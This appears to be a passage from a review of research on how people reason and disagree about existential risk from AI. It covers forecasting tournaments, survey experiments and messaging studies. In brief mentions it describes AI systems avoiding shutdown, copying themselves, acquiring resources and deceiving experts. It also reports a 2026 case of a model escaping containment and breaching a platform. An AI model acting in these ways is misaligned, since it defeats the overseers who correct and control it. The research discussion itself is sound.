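The same mistake can arise from uncertainty about how dangerous AI is in general. A forecaster might think it equally likely that all six steps have a 90% probability and that all six have a 50% probability. The average for each step is 70%, and multiplying the six averages again gives 12%. The correct answer is about 27%, the average of the totals for the two cases (53% and 1.6%).

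Dependence between the steps can also support the sceptics' view. An early accident could frighten governments into acting, which would make the later steps less likely. Several sceptics expected people to respond this way once AI began to cause serious harm.

Another reply is that a catastrophe could happen in several ways. With three independent routes, each with a 12% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be about 32%. The true increase would be smaller because real routes are not independent, since they all require someone to build powerful AI. Even so, a forecaster who estimates the chance of only one detailed story will put the total too low.

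The third reply is that survival also depends on a series of steps. One concerned participant, whom the researchers call Teshi, described the sceptics' method as "default-success", because it assumes that humanity survives unless a series of things goes wrong. Teshi's own method was "default-failure", in which humanity survives only if a series of things goes right. Researchers might have to work out how to control AI, companies might have to use the solution, and governments might have to stop anyone who doesn't. If there are six such requirements, each with a 90% chance of being met, the chance of survival is 53%. If each has a 70% chance, it is 12%.

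Both sides can thus use the same arithmetic to reach opposite conclusions. Teshi's list is the right one if a single uncontrolled system would be enough to end humanity, but the sceptics' list is closer to the truth if most failures would cause limited damage that people could repair. Some concerned participants also denied that their case was a long chain. One of them, Wesley, summed it up as people building something powerful enough to kill everyone without knowing how to control what it would want, and thought this "just isn't that hard to understand".

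### Style, or the burden of proof?

In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that the difference the researchers noticed follows from the positions themselves, in which case it may have nothing to do with how people think. A sceptic can point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, while anyone who predicts a break with precedent needs theory to explain why the future will be different. On this account, sceptics would also argue theoretically if they were predicting something new.

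Parts of the discussion support this. When sceptics had no precedent to rely on, they also reasoned from theory. One argued that advanced AI systems would have an incentive to stop anyone from building deadlier ones. Others argued that deception and violence have drawbacks and so might not be useful to an AI, or that AI trained on human data would learn human values. None of them could point to a superhuman AI that had behaved like this. The concerned participants used precedent where they could, including the fate of other species and the steady growth in computing power.

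But the burden of proof can't explain everything, because the two groups disagreed about who had it. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would soon die out, while concerned participants thought it was that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves. Both groups expected AI to surpass people at most mental work by 2100, so both were forecasting a world without precedent. The sceptics still relied on the usual pace of change, which the concerned participants thought no longer applied. That difference could come from cognitive style or from what each group knows about AI.

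Another reader suggested checking whether the concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments on most subjects or only about AI. Trusting them on most subjects would mean they have a general style of thinking, whether or not it is a good one, while trusting them only about AI could mean they are making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Researchers could test this by giving both groups unfamiliar arguments of different lengths about, say, national debt or fish stocks, with some predicting a sudden break and others predicting that things will stay the same. A general trust in theory would show up in responses to both kinds. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest studying other debates in future research.

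The reader who raised the question of special treatment also thought that the burden-of-proof explanation was probably right but did little to help the concerned side. In that reader's view, long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their accurate predictions. That is a reasonable point, but its strength depends on how far those people's skill extends beyond the questions they have been tested on. Most of the evidence about skilled forecasters concerns political questions that resolve within two years. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other participants, the average question was open for 214 days.

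### People who hear the argument for the first time

The sceptics in the collaboration rejected a theoretical case they knew well, but many other unconcerned people have probably never encountered it. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, the least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety, and only 21% of all respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it reach that goal. Experts who haven't come across this idea can't be said to distrust it, so researchers who find that experts are unmoved by AI risk can't infer a low opinion of theoretical arguments without asking what those experts have read.

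Some people change their estimates after hearing the case. At the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied in 2026, the audience's median probability rose from 50% to 70%. Estimates moved far less in the adversarial collaboration, even though it took eight weeks and the talk was a single event.

Several things probably explain the difference. The Harvard audience was self-selected and heard only one side of the argument, and the study had no comparison group. The sceptics in the collaboration had already spent months on the subject during the tournament and had committed to low estimates in writing. The Harvard question was also broader, since it counted permanent disempowerment. People who attend a lecture about a book may also be unusually open to persuasion by argument, but Kestin and Soares did not test for that.

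### How good were the forecasts?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate of the tournament's groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. If either side had done clearly better, that would have been some reason to trust its way of reasoning.

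Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which they did in July 2025. Across that question and three tests of AI models, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

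On climate technology, by contrast, both experts and superforecasters expected too much progress. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the experts' estimate was nearly twice the superforecasters'. Specialists in both fields thus expected faster change than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The specialists in the two fields were mostly different people, so this doesn't reveal any one person's style, but it suggests that expecting slow change is a good general rule that failed badly for AI.

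The overall scores fit that reading. Individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple methods, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and cautious forecasts score well on such questions.

The sceptics' low estimates depended partly on expecting AI to take a long time to become dangerous, and these results give them reason to shorten that time. The results have much less bearing on whether a powerful AI would have goals that conflict with human survival, because a person can predict test scores by extending a line on a graph, without any theory of AI goals.

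The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether people with more accurate short-run forecasts held different views about long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero. With at most 169 people, the margin of error is about 0.15 either way, so a weak link could exist. For now, a good short-run record is little help in choosing between the two sides.

### Would real examples persuade the sceptics?

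Rosenberg and colleagues write that sceptics would change their views if they saw AI do the dangerous things the theory predicts. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

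Judging by their own estimates, some sceptics would change their minds very little after such a finding. A participant called Flint, whose answers on this question were typical of the sceptics, put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1.1% and would raise it to 1.3% if METR reported those abilities. Another sceptic, Blake, would go from 0.20% to 0.22% if a leading AI model proved able to deceive human experts over a long period.

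Low starting estimates do limit how far a sceptic can expect to move. If *C* is a catastrophe and *E* is some piece of evidence, the rules of probability require that

P(*C* given *E*) ≤ P(*C*) / P(*E*).

Blake gave the deception a 10% chance, so Blake's estimate after seeing it could have risen from 0.20% to as much as 2% (0.20% / 10%), but it barely rose. The rule set no limit for Flint, who gave the METR finding only a 1% chance.

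People who doubt that AI is dangerous may have been imagining mild examples, since they are likely to picture a harmless system that meets the wording of the question on a technicality. A real case might alarm them more. People are also poor at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants mostly did not expect new policies to change their estimates much, but some later lowered their estimates because of new interest from policymakers. Even bad news would reassure some concerned participants. Zoe, one of them, would drop from 21% to 18% after the same demonstration of deception. On the similar METR question, some concerned participants reasoned that a clear warning would lead governments to act.

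The obvious test is to survey the same 22 people again, but no such survey seems to have been published. The closest substitute is a panel of experts and superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 panel members rated how important AI would be by 2040, nine months after answering the same question. The ten-level scale places electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters, who were the more cautious group, moved further, as one would expect of people who wait for evidence. But the scale measures importance rather than risk, and about 70% of the superforecasters thought that AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive.

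In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel's median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%. Superforecasters are evidently willing to predict serious harm from AI. But such an event would be far less severe than extinction, and the sceptics in the collaboration had also considered lesser disasters much more likely than the end of humanity.

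In July 2026, after that survey had closed, an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). Forecasts made since then would be a better test of whether real incidents persuade sceptics, especially if researchers asked about extinction and lesser harms separately. One of the collaboration's cruxes already concerns later forecasts, namely whether the tournament's superforecasters would put the existential risk from AI by 2100 at 5% or more if surveyed again in 2030. The sceptics expected to learn more from the answer to this question than from the answer to any other.

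## Does a risk worry people less when it is described in the abstract?

There is only weak evidence that a risk worries people less when it is described in the abstract. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration wanted to see real examples of dangerous AI, and some campaigners think the general public needs something similar because talk of human extinction is too abstract to move people. But a very large replication gave little support to the best-known theory linking distance and abstraction. Experiments with messages about AI have changed both the topic and how concrete the message was, so they can't show which of the two made the difference.

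### What construal-level theory predicts

Construal-level theory holds that people picture distant things abstractly and near things concretely, and that how they picture something affects what they think and do. Distance here is psychological, meaning how far off something feels in time, space, social closeness or likelihood. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first claim with a friend's wedding. A year beforehand, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and of celebrating the couple's love. The day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

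Extinction from AI is distant in most of these ways. Many people think it is unlikely or decades off, and it would happen to humanity as a whole, which feels more remote than a friend or a neighbour. Distance in space hardly applies, since extinction would happen everywhere. The theory therefore predicts that people will think of it abstractly, as "the end of humanity", rather than picture, say, empty shelves at their local supermarket.

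It is less clear how this should affect worry. An abstract picture emphasizes the meaning of an event and leaves out the practical details. Someone who pictures extinction this way might be more struck by how much would be lost, but might also struggle to imagine how it could happen and so feel little urgency. Campaigners who say that abstract messages fail are relying on the second possibility, but both are consistent with the theory.

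The theory concerns a temporary state of mind, so evidence for or against it can't show whether people with a high need for cognition worry more about AI than others do.

### A replication in 27 countries and regions

Calderon and colleagues tested whether distance makes people think more abstractly. They randomly assigned 11,775 participants, with an average age of about 22, to imagine everyday actions as near or distant. For each action, participants chose between a concrete description and an abstract one, such as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house" for "locking a door". The researchers counted the abstract choices.

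The experiments on time and space repeated two influential studies. The researchers found no suitable study to repeat for social distance or likelihood, so they adapted the same method. In the table, a positive *d* means that people chose more abstract descriptions for distant actions, as the theory predicts.

| Distance | Near and distant versions | Original effect (*d*) | Replication effect (*d*) and 95% confidence interval |
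|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow; next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | A new home just outside one's own city; one near a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social | Someone similar to oneself; someone very different | No original | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | A 95% chance that a friend will move house; a 5% chance | No original | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

The effect of time was less than a tenth the size of the original effect. People who imagined acting next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, while people who imagined acting tomorrow chose 9.09. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person who imagined acting next year would have the more abstract score only about 52% of the time.

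Social distance had almost no effect on how abstractly people thought (0.006) once Calderon and colleagues corrected for a flaw in the test. The abstract descriptions tend to sound more positive, and participants preferred positive descriptions for people like themselves, so social distance had appeared to make people think more concretely. The same correction raised the effect of time slightly, to 0.12.

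Weak methods are unlikely to explain such small effects. In a separate check, participants felt a large difference between the near and distant versions (*d* from 0.98 for time to 1.98 for likelihood). Asking people to think in abstract or concrete terms also has a large effect on which descriptions they choose (*d* = 1.42). But the original studies had only 32 and 68 participants, and if journals mostly publish the striking results of such small studies, the published effects will be too large.

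Part of the theory could still be right. The test covered only one form of abstraction, thinking about why people do something rather than how, and a year is short compared with the decades in many AI forecasts. Calderon and colleagues also did not test whether an abstract picture changes people's judgements. Campaigners' use of concrete words to describe a distant danger might work even if distance has no effect on how people picture things.

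But distance now looks like a poor explanation for a lack of worry, at least if it has to work through abstraction. Suppose that picturing AI extinction one standard deviation more abstractly lowered worry by half a standard deviation, which would be a large effect. A delay that made people's pictures 0.08 standard deviations more abstract would then lower worry by

0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04

standard deviations. An experiment would need about 20,000 people to detect that reliably.

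### What headlines about extinction do

The largest experiments on messages about existential risk from AI tested a different concern, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 9,300 people in the US and 1,500 in the UK. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep the quality of the writing similar across topics.

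The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points, but that increase was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would confirm three or four of them.

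The experiments showed no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracted people from AI's present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms too (0.18 points out of five), perhaps because the headlines made them more uneasy about AI in general. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where ratings of the impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points out of ten. This drop narrowly missed the corrected threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment found a small, unreliable increase instead. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, points out that extinction warnings could still divert funding or regulators' attention, which a survey of individuals can't detect.

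In every group, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally. *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a University of Zurich press release about the research, presents these results as a contrast between abstract scenarios and tangible problems. But the ratings can be explained without abstraction, because the likelihood question covered only the next ten years and biased AI systems already exist. Even someone very worried about extinction should rate present harms as more likely.

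These experiments show the effect of messages, not of thinking style, since random assignment gives each group roughly the same mix of reflective and unreflective people. To learn about style, Hoes and Gilardi would have had to measure it and check whether the headlines affected some kinds of thinkers more than others. They also asked about capability, likelihood and impact, none of which is quite the same as worry.

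### The campaigners' case for concrete messages

The Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group that wants the public to demand action on AI, argues that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives the foundation's reasons. People avoid reminders of death and defend themselves against messages that contain them. They underestimate exponential growth. They also engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, which is hard to do with an AI takeover.

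In October 2025, researchers showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by children and then weapons of mass destruction. Existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This is useful evidence about which messages people prefer, but it doesn't show that concreteness is the reason. Weapons of mass destruction are outside most people's experience, yet messages about them did better than messages about mental health or inequality. One of the weakest messages was very concrete and personal: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It lowered the average for the mental health theme. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme mattered more than how a message presented it. People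 may simply care more about jobs and children, however a message describes them.

The method also has no baseline, so it can't show whether a theme made people more or less worried. One of the six themes had to come last, even if all six would have increased worry. Hoes and Gilardi had a comparison group, and their extinction headlines moved opinion in the direction a campaigner would want. This is some evidence against Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging" with the message, though an average increase could hide some people who rejected it.

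The two results can both be right because they concern different things. The foundation wants people to sign petitions and contact politicians, and by its own account about 60% of the public were already concerned about losing control of AI. A message can make people more worried without giving them any idea what to do, and a campaigner might well then prefer to talk about jobs. That preference wouldn't show that the extinction message had failed to worry people.

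Other recent work doesn't settle whether concrete descriptions of a risk worry people more. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception* reports that people saw AI as more of an existential threat after learning about social media on which AI agents talk only to one another, especially if they were heavy users of AI. This example is concrete and current, but it was probably also new to many of them, and the novelty alone could have alarmed them. *First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use Is Linked to Greater Perception* (2025) links using "we" rather than "I" to seeing AI as a greater threat, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the most personal wording is always the most alarming.

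A proper test would describe the same catastrophe both abstractly and concretely. In both versions, AI would kill everyone by the same date and by the same means, but one would refer to "the loss of human life worldwide" and the other would follow a particular town through its last week. Participants would report their worry and their probability estimate separately. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, call for a related experiment comparing questions about extinction in general with questions about a single cause.

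The probability estimates in such experiments would need careful reading, because a specific story can never be more likely than the general outcome it is an example of. If *A* is extinction from AI and *B* is a particular way for it to happen, then

P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*A*).

Suppose one group gave a higher probability for "AI designs a virus that kills everyone by 2100" than a similar group gave for "AI causes human extinction by 2100". The two sets of answers would be inconsistent, but the experiment would not show whether the detail had made people overestimate the danger or the general wording had made them overlook some of it.

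### Stories about one's own life

If concrete detail helps, a story about the reader's own life ought to help most. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that writes such stories with the reader. Participants fill in a form about their circumstances, and the system uses the answers to write an opening. They then continue the story for six or seven minutes, and the system suggests the next few words whenever they pause.

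The researchers tested it on two risks other than AI. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, participants wrote about having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the US government had cut funding for scientific training. In the second, with 894 people, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. One comparison group read a story by an expert on the same subject, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

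| Increase, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

The personalised stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but support for action rose much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. In the science funding experiment, attitudes changed among people who knew little about the subject and hardly at all among the rest. The explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the two experiments also used different questions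 to measure attitudes.

The expert stories were also concrete. One was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. The comparison with them therefore shows what a concrete story gains from being personal and interactive, but doesn't test concrete descriptions against abstract ones.

Existential risk from AI could resemble either subject. AI is constantly in the news, so people may have firm opinions about it, but few seem to have a settled estimate of the chance of extinction. A personalised story might therefore move people who are new to the subject and have little effect on those who know the arguments.

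Extinction would also be harder to write about believably. Participants were struck by how many ordinary things depend on satellites, such as card payments and navigation. No equally familiar failure leads step by step to the end of humanity. Even with satellites, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Details can also backfire. In the first experiment, the 14-month wait was among the things participants praised most often. It was also among those they criticised most often, because it gave doubters a specific claim to reject.

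Some participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped considering the policy. This may be a particular problem when the risk is extinction, since the loss of humanity's future doesn't happen to any one person.

### How people value a distant loss

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied how people value that loss. As with their finding on cognitive reflection, they asked whether the step from 80% of people dying to everyone dying is worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80% dying. Anyone who says yes treats extinction as uniquely bad. The sample was 1,251 people in the UK and 855 in the US, and each person saw one of five versions of the question. The percentages exclude the minority who did not rank no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst.

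| Version | Extinction uniquely bad, UK | Extinction uniquely bad, US |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but survivors eventually build a near-perfect world | 77% | 67% |

The reminder about the long-term future roughly doubled the share who saw extinction as uniquely bad, although it was only a few general sentences with no characters or scenes. Thinking about zebras or infertility also raised the share, though the US result for infertility could be due to chance. Schubert and colleagues attribute these results to people's normal focus on the immediate suffering, which is nearly as great when 80% of people die as when everyone does.

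This complicates the advice to be concrete. A vivid account of people dying may well make a catastrophe more frightening, but it also draws attention to what extinction has in common with lesser disasters, whereas abstract language about humanity's future draws attention to how extinction differs from them. Among people who already worked on or cared most about existential risk, 24 of the 28 who answered the basic version saw extinction as uniquely bad without that reminder. They may have taken up the cause because they already held that view.

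Seeing the stakes more clearly doesn't necessarily change what people want society to do. In January 2023, Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction from any cause would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. That comparison lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But the two groups' priorities were practically the same when they weighed extinction against healthcare, education and other issues.

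In another experiment by Coleman and colleagues, people took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying the size of a harm by its probability. The lesson did not raise the priority they gave to extinction either, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, compared with 12% among people who had not taken it. The researchers suspect that people's priorities are fairly fixed, which would limit how much any description of the risk, abstract or concrete, could change them.

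## Do people doubt powerful AI because they would rather not have it?

People may also reject a warning about AI, however it is worded, because they don't want it to be true. Experiments suggest this happens to a small degree, since participants were less willing to agree with AI forecasts that came with bad consequences. But the welcome and unwelcome forecasts also made different claims, so some participants may have found the unwelcome ones less likely. None of the experiments asked about extinction.

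The two sides of the debate accuse each other of letting feelings decide their views. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, includes the arguments that researchers and institutions deny the danger because it unsettles them, and that AI threatens the status of prominent scientists, who are used to being the smartest people around.

### How a wish could lower an estimate

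Motivated reasoning often means examining unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence, and seldom involves a decision to ignore the facts. Someone who dislikes the idea of powerful AI might readily accept a report that a chatbot failed at simple arithmetic, but look for flaws in a report that another passed a medical exam. The flaws may well be real. After a few years of this, though, the person will know many more reasons to doubt AI than to take it seriously.

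Such habits could easily affect forecasts about AI. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an article on a website for AI safety research, argues that bias has more influence where there is less direct evidence and builds up over the stages of a complex argument. In the six-step chain to catastrophe, a person who gives each step a 70% chance gets a total of about 12%. If wishful thinking lowers each step to 65%, the total falls to about 7.5%. If a wish to be proved right about the danger raises each step to 75%, it rises to about 18%. A shift of five points per step therefore changes the total noticeably, but not nearly enough to explain the sceptics' 0.12%.

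At least two wishes could lower a person's estimate of existential risk. Someone who would hate to live alongside superhuman machines may doubt that anyone can build them, while someone looking forward to what AI will do for medicine may be sure that it will become very powerful but play down the danger. Evidence of the first bias isn't evidence of the second.

Wishful thinking also does little to explain why people disagree about extinction in particular. Almost everyone wants humanity to survive, so that wish should lower nearly all estimates of the risk. It could explain a gap between two people's estimates only if it were much stronger in one of them, or if other wishes competed with it. It also doesn't keep the public's estimates close to zero, since the average answer in Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey was 26%.

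May argues in *Why smart people make weak arguments* that people who stand to profit from AI come to believe their own hype, while intellectuals and artists whose livelihoods it threatens accept weak arguments against it. But this argument is about AI in general. A threatened illustrator might conclude either that AI is useless or that it is dangerous, and only the first conclusion is doubt about powerful AI.

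### Underestimating growth without wanting to

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. It could make people expect powerful AI too late even if they had no feelings about it. Suppose that AI can do jobs that take a skilled person one hour, and that the length of job it can handle doubles every year. After *n* years it can handle jobs of

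2ⁿ hours.

Someone who sees a rise from one hour to two in the first year, and expects another hour every year, will predict 1 + *n* hours after *n* years. If the figure instead doubles every year, it will be 8 hours after three years, when the prediction is 4. After ten years it will be 1,024 hours, or about half a year of full-time work, and the prediction will be 11.

Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, call the evidence for this bias wide and robust, and apply it to matters from loans to pandemics. Meikle (2018), in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Utah, tested for it by asking 455 participants to imagine putting $1 in a bank at one of six interest rates, from 10% to 500% a year, and to guess its value after 20 and 40 years without calculating. At 50% a year, a dollar grows to about $3,325 in 20 years and $11 million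 in 40. The size of the errors implies median guesses of about $40 and $135.

Meikle concluded that people become less accurate as growth gets faster. Errors measured in dollars were almost bound to increase, because the correct answers become enormous. The share of people who guessed too low is better evidence. For the 20-year question, it rose from 61% at an interest rate of 10% to 98% at 50%.

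It is less certain that the same bias affects forecasts of AI. In the savings question, people were told the growth rate and that it would continue. With AI, they have to judge for themselves what is growing, how fast and for how long, and computing power can double without AI becoming twice as useful. Exponential growth also has to stop somewhere. In one of Meikle's illustrations, a disease starts with one person and the number of cases doubles every day. On day 27 it has reached less than 1% of the world's 7.5 billion people, and a week later it has reached everyone, so cases cannot double again. Whether it is a mistake to distrust a growth curve therefore depends on how far off the limit is.

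Even people who expect rapid AI progress sometimes underestimate it. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters study how fast AI's abilities are growing, wrote that AI coding had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Denial and unfamiliarity with exponential growth are unlikely explanations, because the forecasters were already following a measured trend. New models and revised measurements both showed that the trend was faster than they had assumed.

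### What people expected of AI in 2017

Two of the dissertation's surveys are now mainly of historical interest. In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 Americans when computers or robots would be able to do each of 12 tasks. Computers had already done four of them: beating a human at matching images, identifying types of cancer, beating a professional at poker and scanning legal documents for errors. The median answers for these four ranged from 2020 to 2030, and between 5% and 15% said "never". About 30% thought a computer would never produce music that people couldn't tell from human music, and 52% thought one would never write a blockbuster screenplay.

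The survey shows that many people's answers were out of date, but not why. The poker program Libratus had beaten four professionals only that year. Someone who had missed the news could have answered "2020" without misjudging growth or wanting humans to remain superior to AI.

In the other survey, the public predicted faster progress than AI experts had, the opposite of what Meikle expected. Each of the 388 participants gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of one of two milestones. For AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, the public's median was 2040 and the experts' was 2045. For a computer passing an hour-long Turing test, in which a person exchanging typed messages with it can't tell whether it is human, the public's median was 2030 and the experts' was 2040. The Turing test experts were 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence,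 so they were unlikely to be sceptics.

This counts against the idea that people deny that machines will match them. It also gives no sign of exponential growth bias, which should have made the public's dates later. However, the experts had answered between 2009 and 2013, and expert opinion can move quickly, so experts asked in 2017 might have given earlier dates than the public. When Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, the date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in their survey the year before.

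### Humans or chimpanzees

Meikle tested the effect of wishes more directly in three experiments. The participants were Americans who earned 10 to 30 cents each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They rated how much they agreed with forecasts on a scale from 1 to 7.

In one experiment, 802 people first compared the intelligence of computers and humans, choosing which was ahead and whether by a factor of 100, 1,000 or a million. They then chose how much more intelligent computers become each year, from 1% to 250%. The survey worked out what these choices implied for 50 years later. Someone who thought that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent, and that computers improved by 50% a year, learned that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans, because

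1.5⁵⁰ / 1,000 ≈ 638,000.

Half the participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans. Everyone had supplied their own numbers, so Meikle interpreted any extra disagreement in the human group as resistance to an unwelcome conclusion. Average agreement was 4.29 in the human group and 4.54 in the chimpanzee group, about 0.16 standard deviations apart. A randomly chosen person from the chimpanzee group would agree more than a randomly chosen person from the human group about 54% of the time. Among the 318 people who had chosen growth of 50% or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89, about 0.36 standard deviations apart.

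The two groups were probably judging different claims, however. A participant could reasonably think that computers were behind humans but already 1,000 times more intelligent than chimpanzees. If that person chose growth of 50% a year, they would be told that computers would become about 638 billion times more intelligent than chimpanzees. Some results in the human group also weren't unwelcome. A person who put humans 1,000 times ahead and chose growth of 1% was told that humans would still be about 600 times more intelligent than computers. Looking only at people who chose fast growth solves this second problem but leaves the different starting points. It may also make the two groups differ in other ways, because people chose the growth rate after reading about humans or chimpanzees.

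The forecasts are also hard to make sense of. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions the common assumption that all minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. Someone who shared those doubts might pick an answer because the survey required one, then hesitate to accept "600,000 times more intelligent". They might hesitate more when the comparison is with humans, whose varied abilities they know well.

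Even among people who had chosen fast growth, average agreement in the human group was slightly above the midpoint of the scale, so the participants weren't in denial.

### Forecasts with good and bad endings

In the second experiment, 639 people read four forecasts. The core claims were the same for everyone. One was that by 2060 computers or robots would be able to do most of what people do now. One group read only the core claims. For this forecast, a second group also read that the change would give humans the freedom to pursue their passions, and a third that it would create mass unemployment. Before rating each forecast, participants wrote a paragraph on how they would feel if it were true. Average agreement was 4.16 for the neutral forecasts, 4.15 for the good ones and 3.66 for the bad ones.

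However, "thus creating mass unemployment" is a further claim, which people can reject on its merits. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that computers will be able to do most tasks by 2060. If they think this would then have a 50% chance of causing mass unemployment and a 90% chance of giving people more freedom, they should give the bad forecast a 30% chance and the good one a 54% chance. They should therefore agree more with the good forecast, whatever they hope for.

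The forecasts about self-driving cars are even less alike. The good version was that people would be able to sleep, eat or watch films on the way, which is close to a truism if every car drives itself. The bad version was that humans would no longer be allowed to drive, which would require a change in the law. Some participants may also have disagreed with the bad version to express their objection to a ban. Asking for a percentage chance would have made that less likely.

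People didn't agree with the good forecasts more than with the neutral ones, as they should have if they believed whatever they would like to be true. Perhaps bad news makes people less willing to agree with a forecast, while good news has no effect. Or perhaps the good endings did make people more willing to agree, but each ending was also an extra claim, which made the forecast less believable by about the same amount.

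One forecast, that computers would be far more capable than humans in every way by 2080, came fairly close to existential risk. The bad version described this as "allowing computers to govern humans", and the good version as allowing them to solve problems such as world hunger. Meikle averaged each person's four answers, so the result for this forecast alone is unknown.

### A future without jobs

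The third experiment combined good and bad outcomes with different growth rates. Its 909 participants read that computers would soon either help humans with 50,000 American jobs or replace them in those jobs, and that the number would rise each year by another 50,000, by 10% or by 50%. They wrote for three minutes about the benefits or drawbacks of such a world, then rated their agreement with a forecast. The forecast was either that computers would help humans with essentially all jobs and bring prosperity, or that they would replace humans in essentially all jobs and bring unemployment and poverty. Average agreement was 4.09 for the desirable forecast and 3.48 for the aversive one.

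Even the core claims differ here, because a machine that can replace a worker has to be more capable than one that only helps. A participant with no preference could reasonably find the aversive version less likely.

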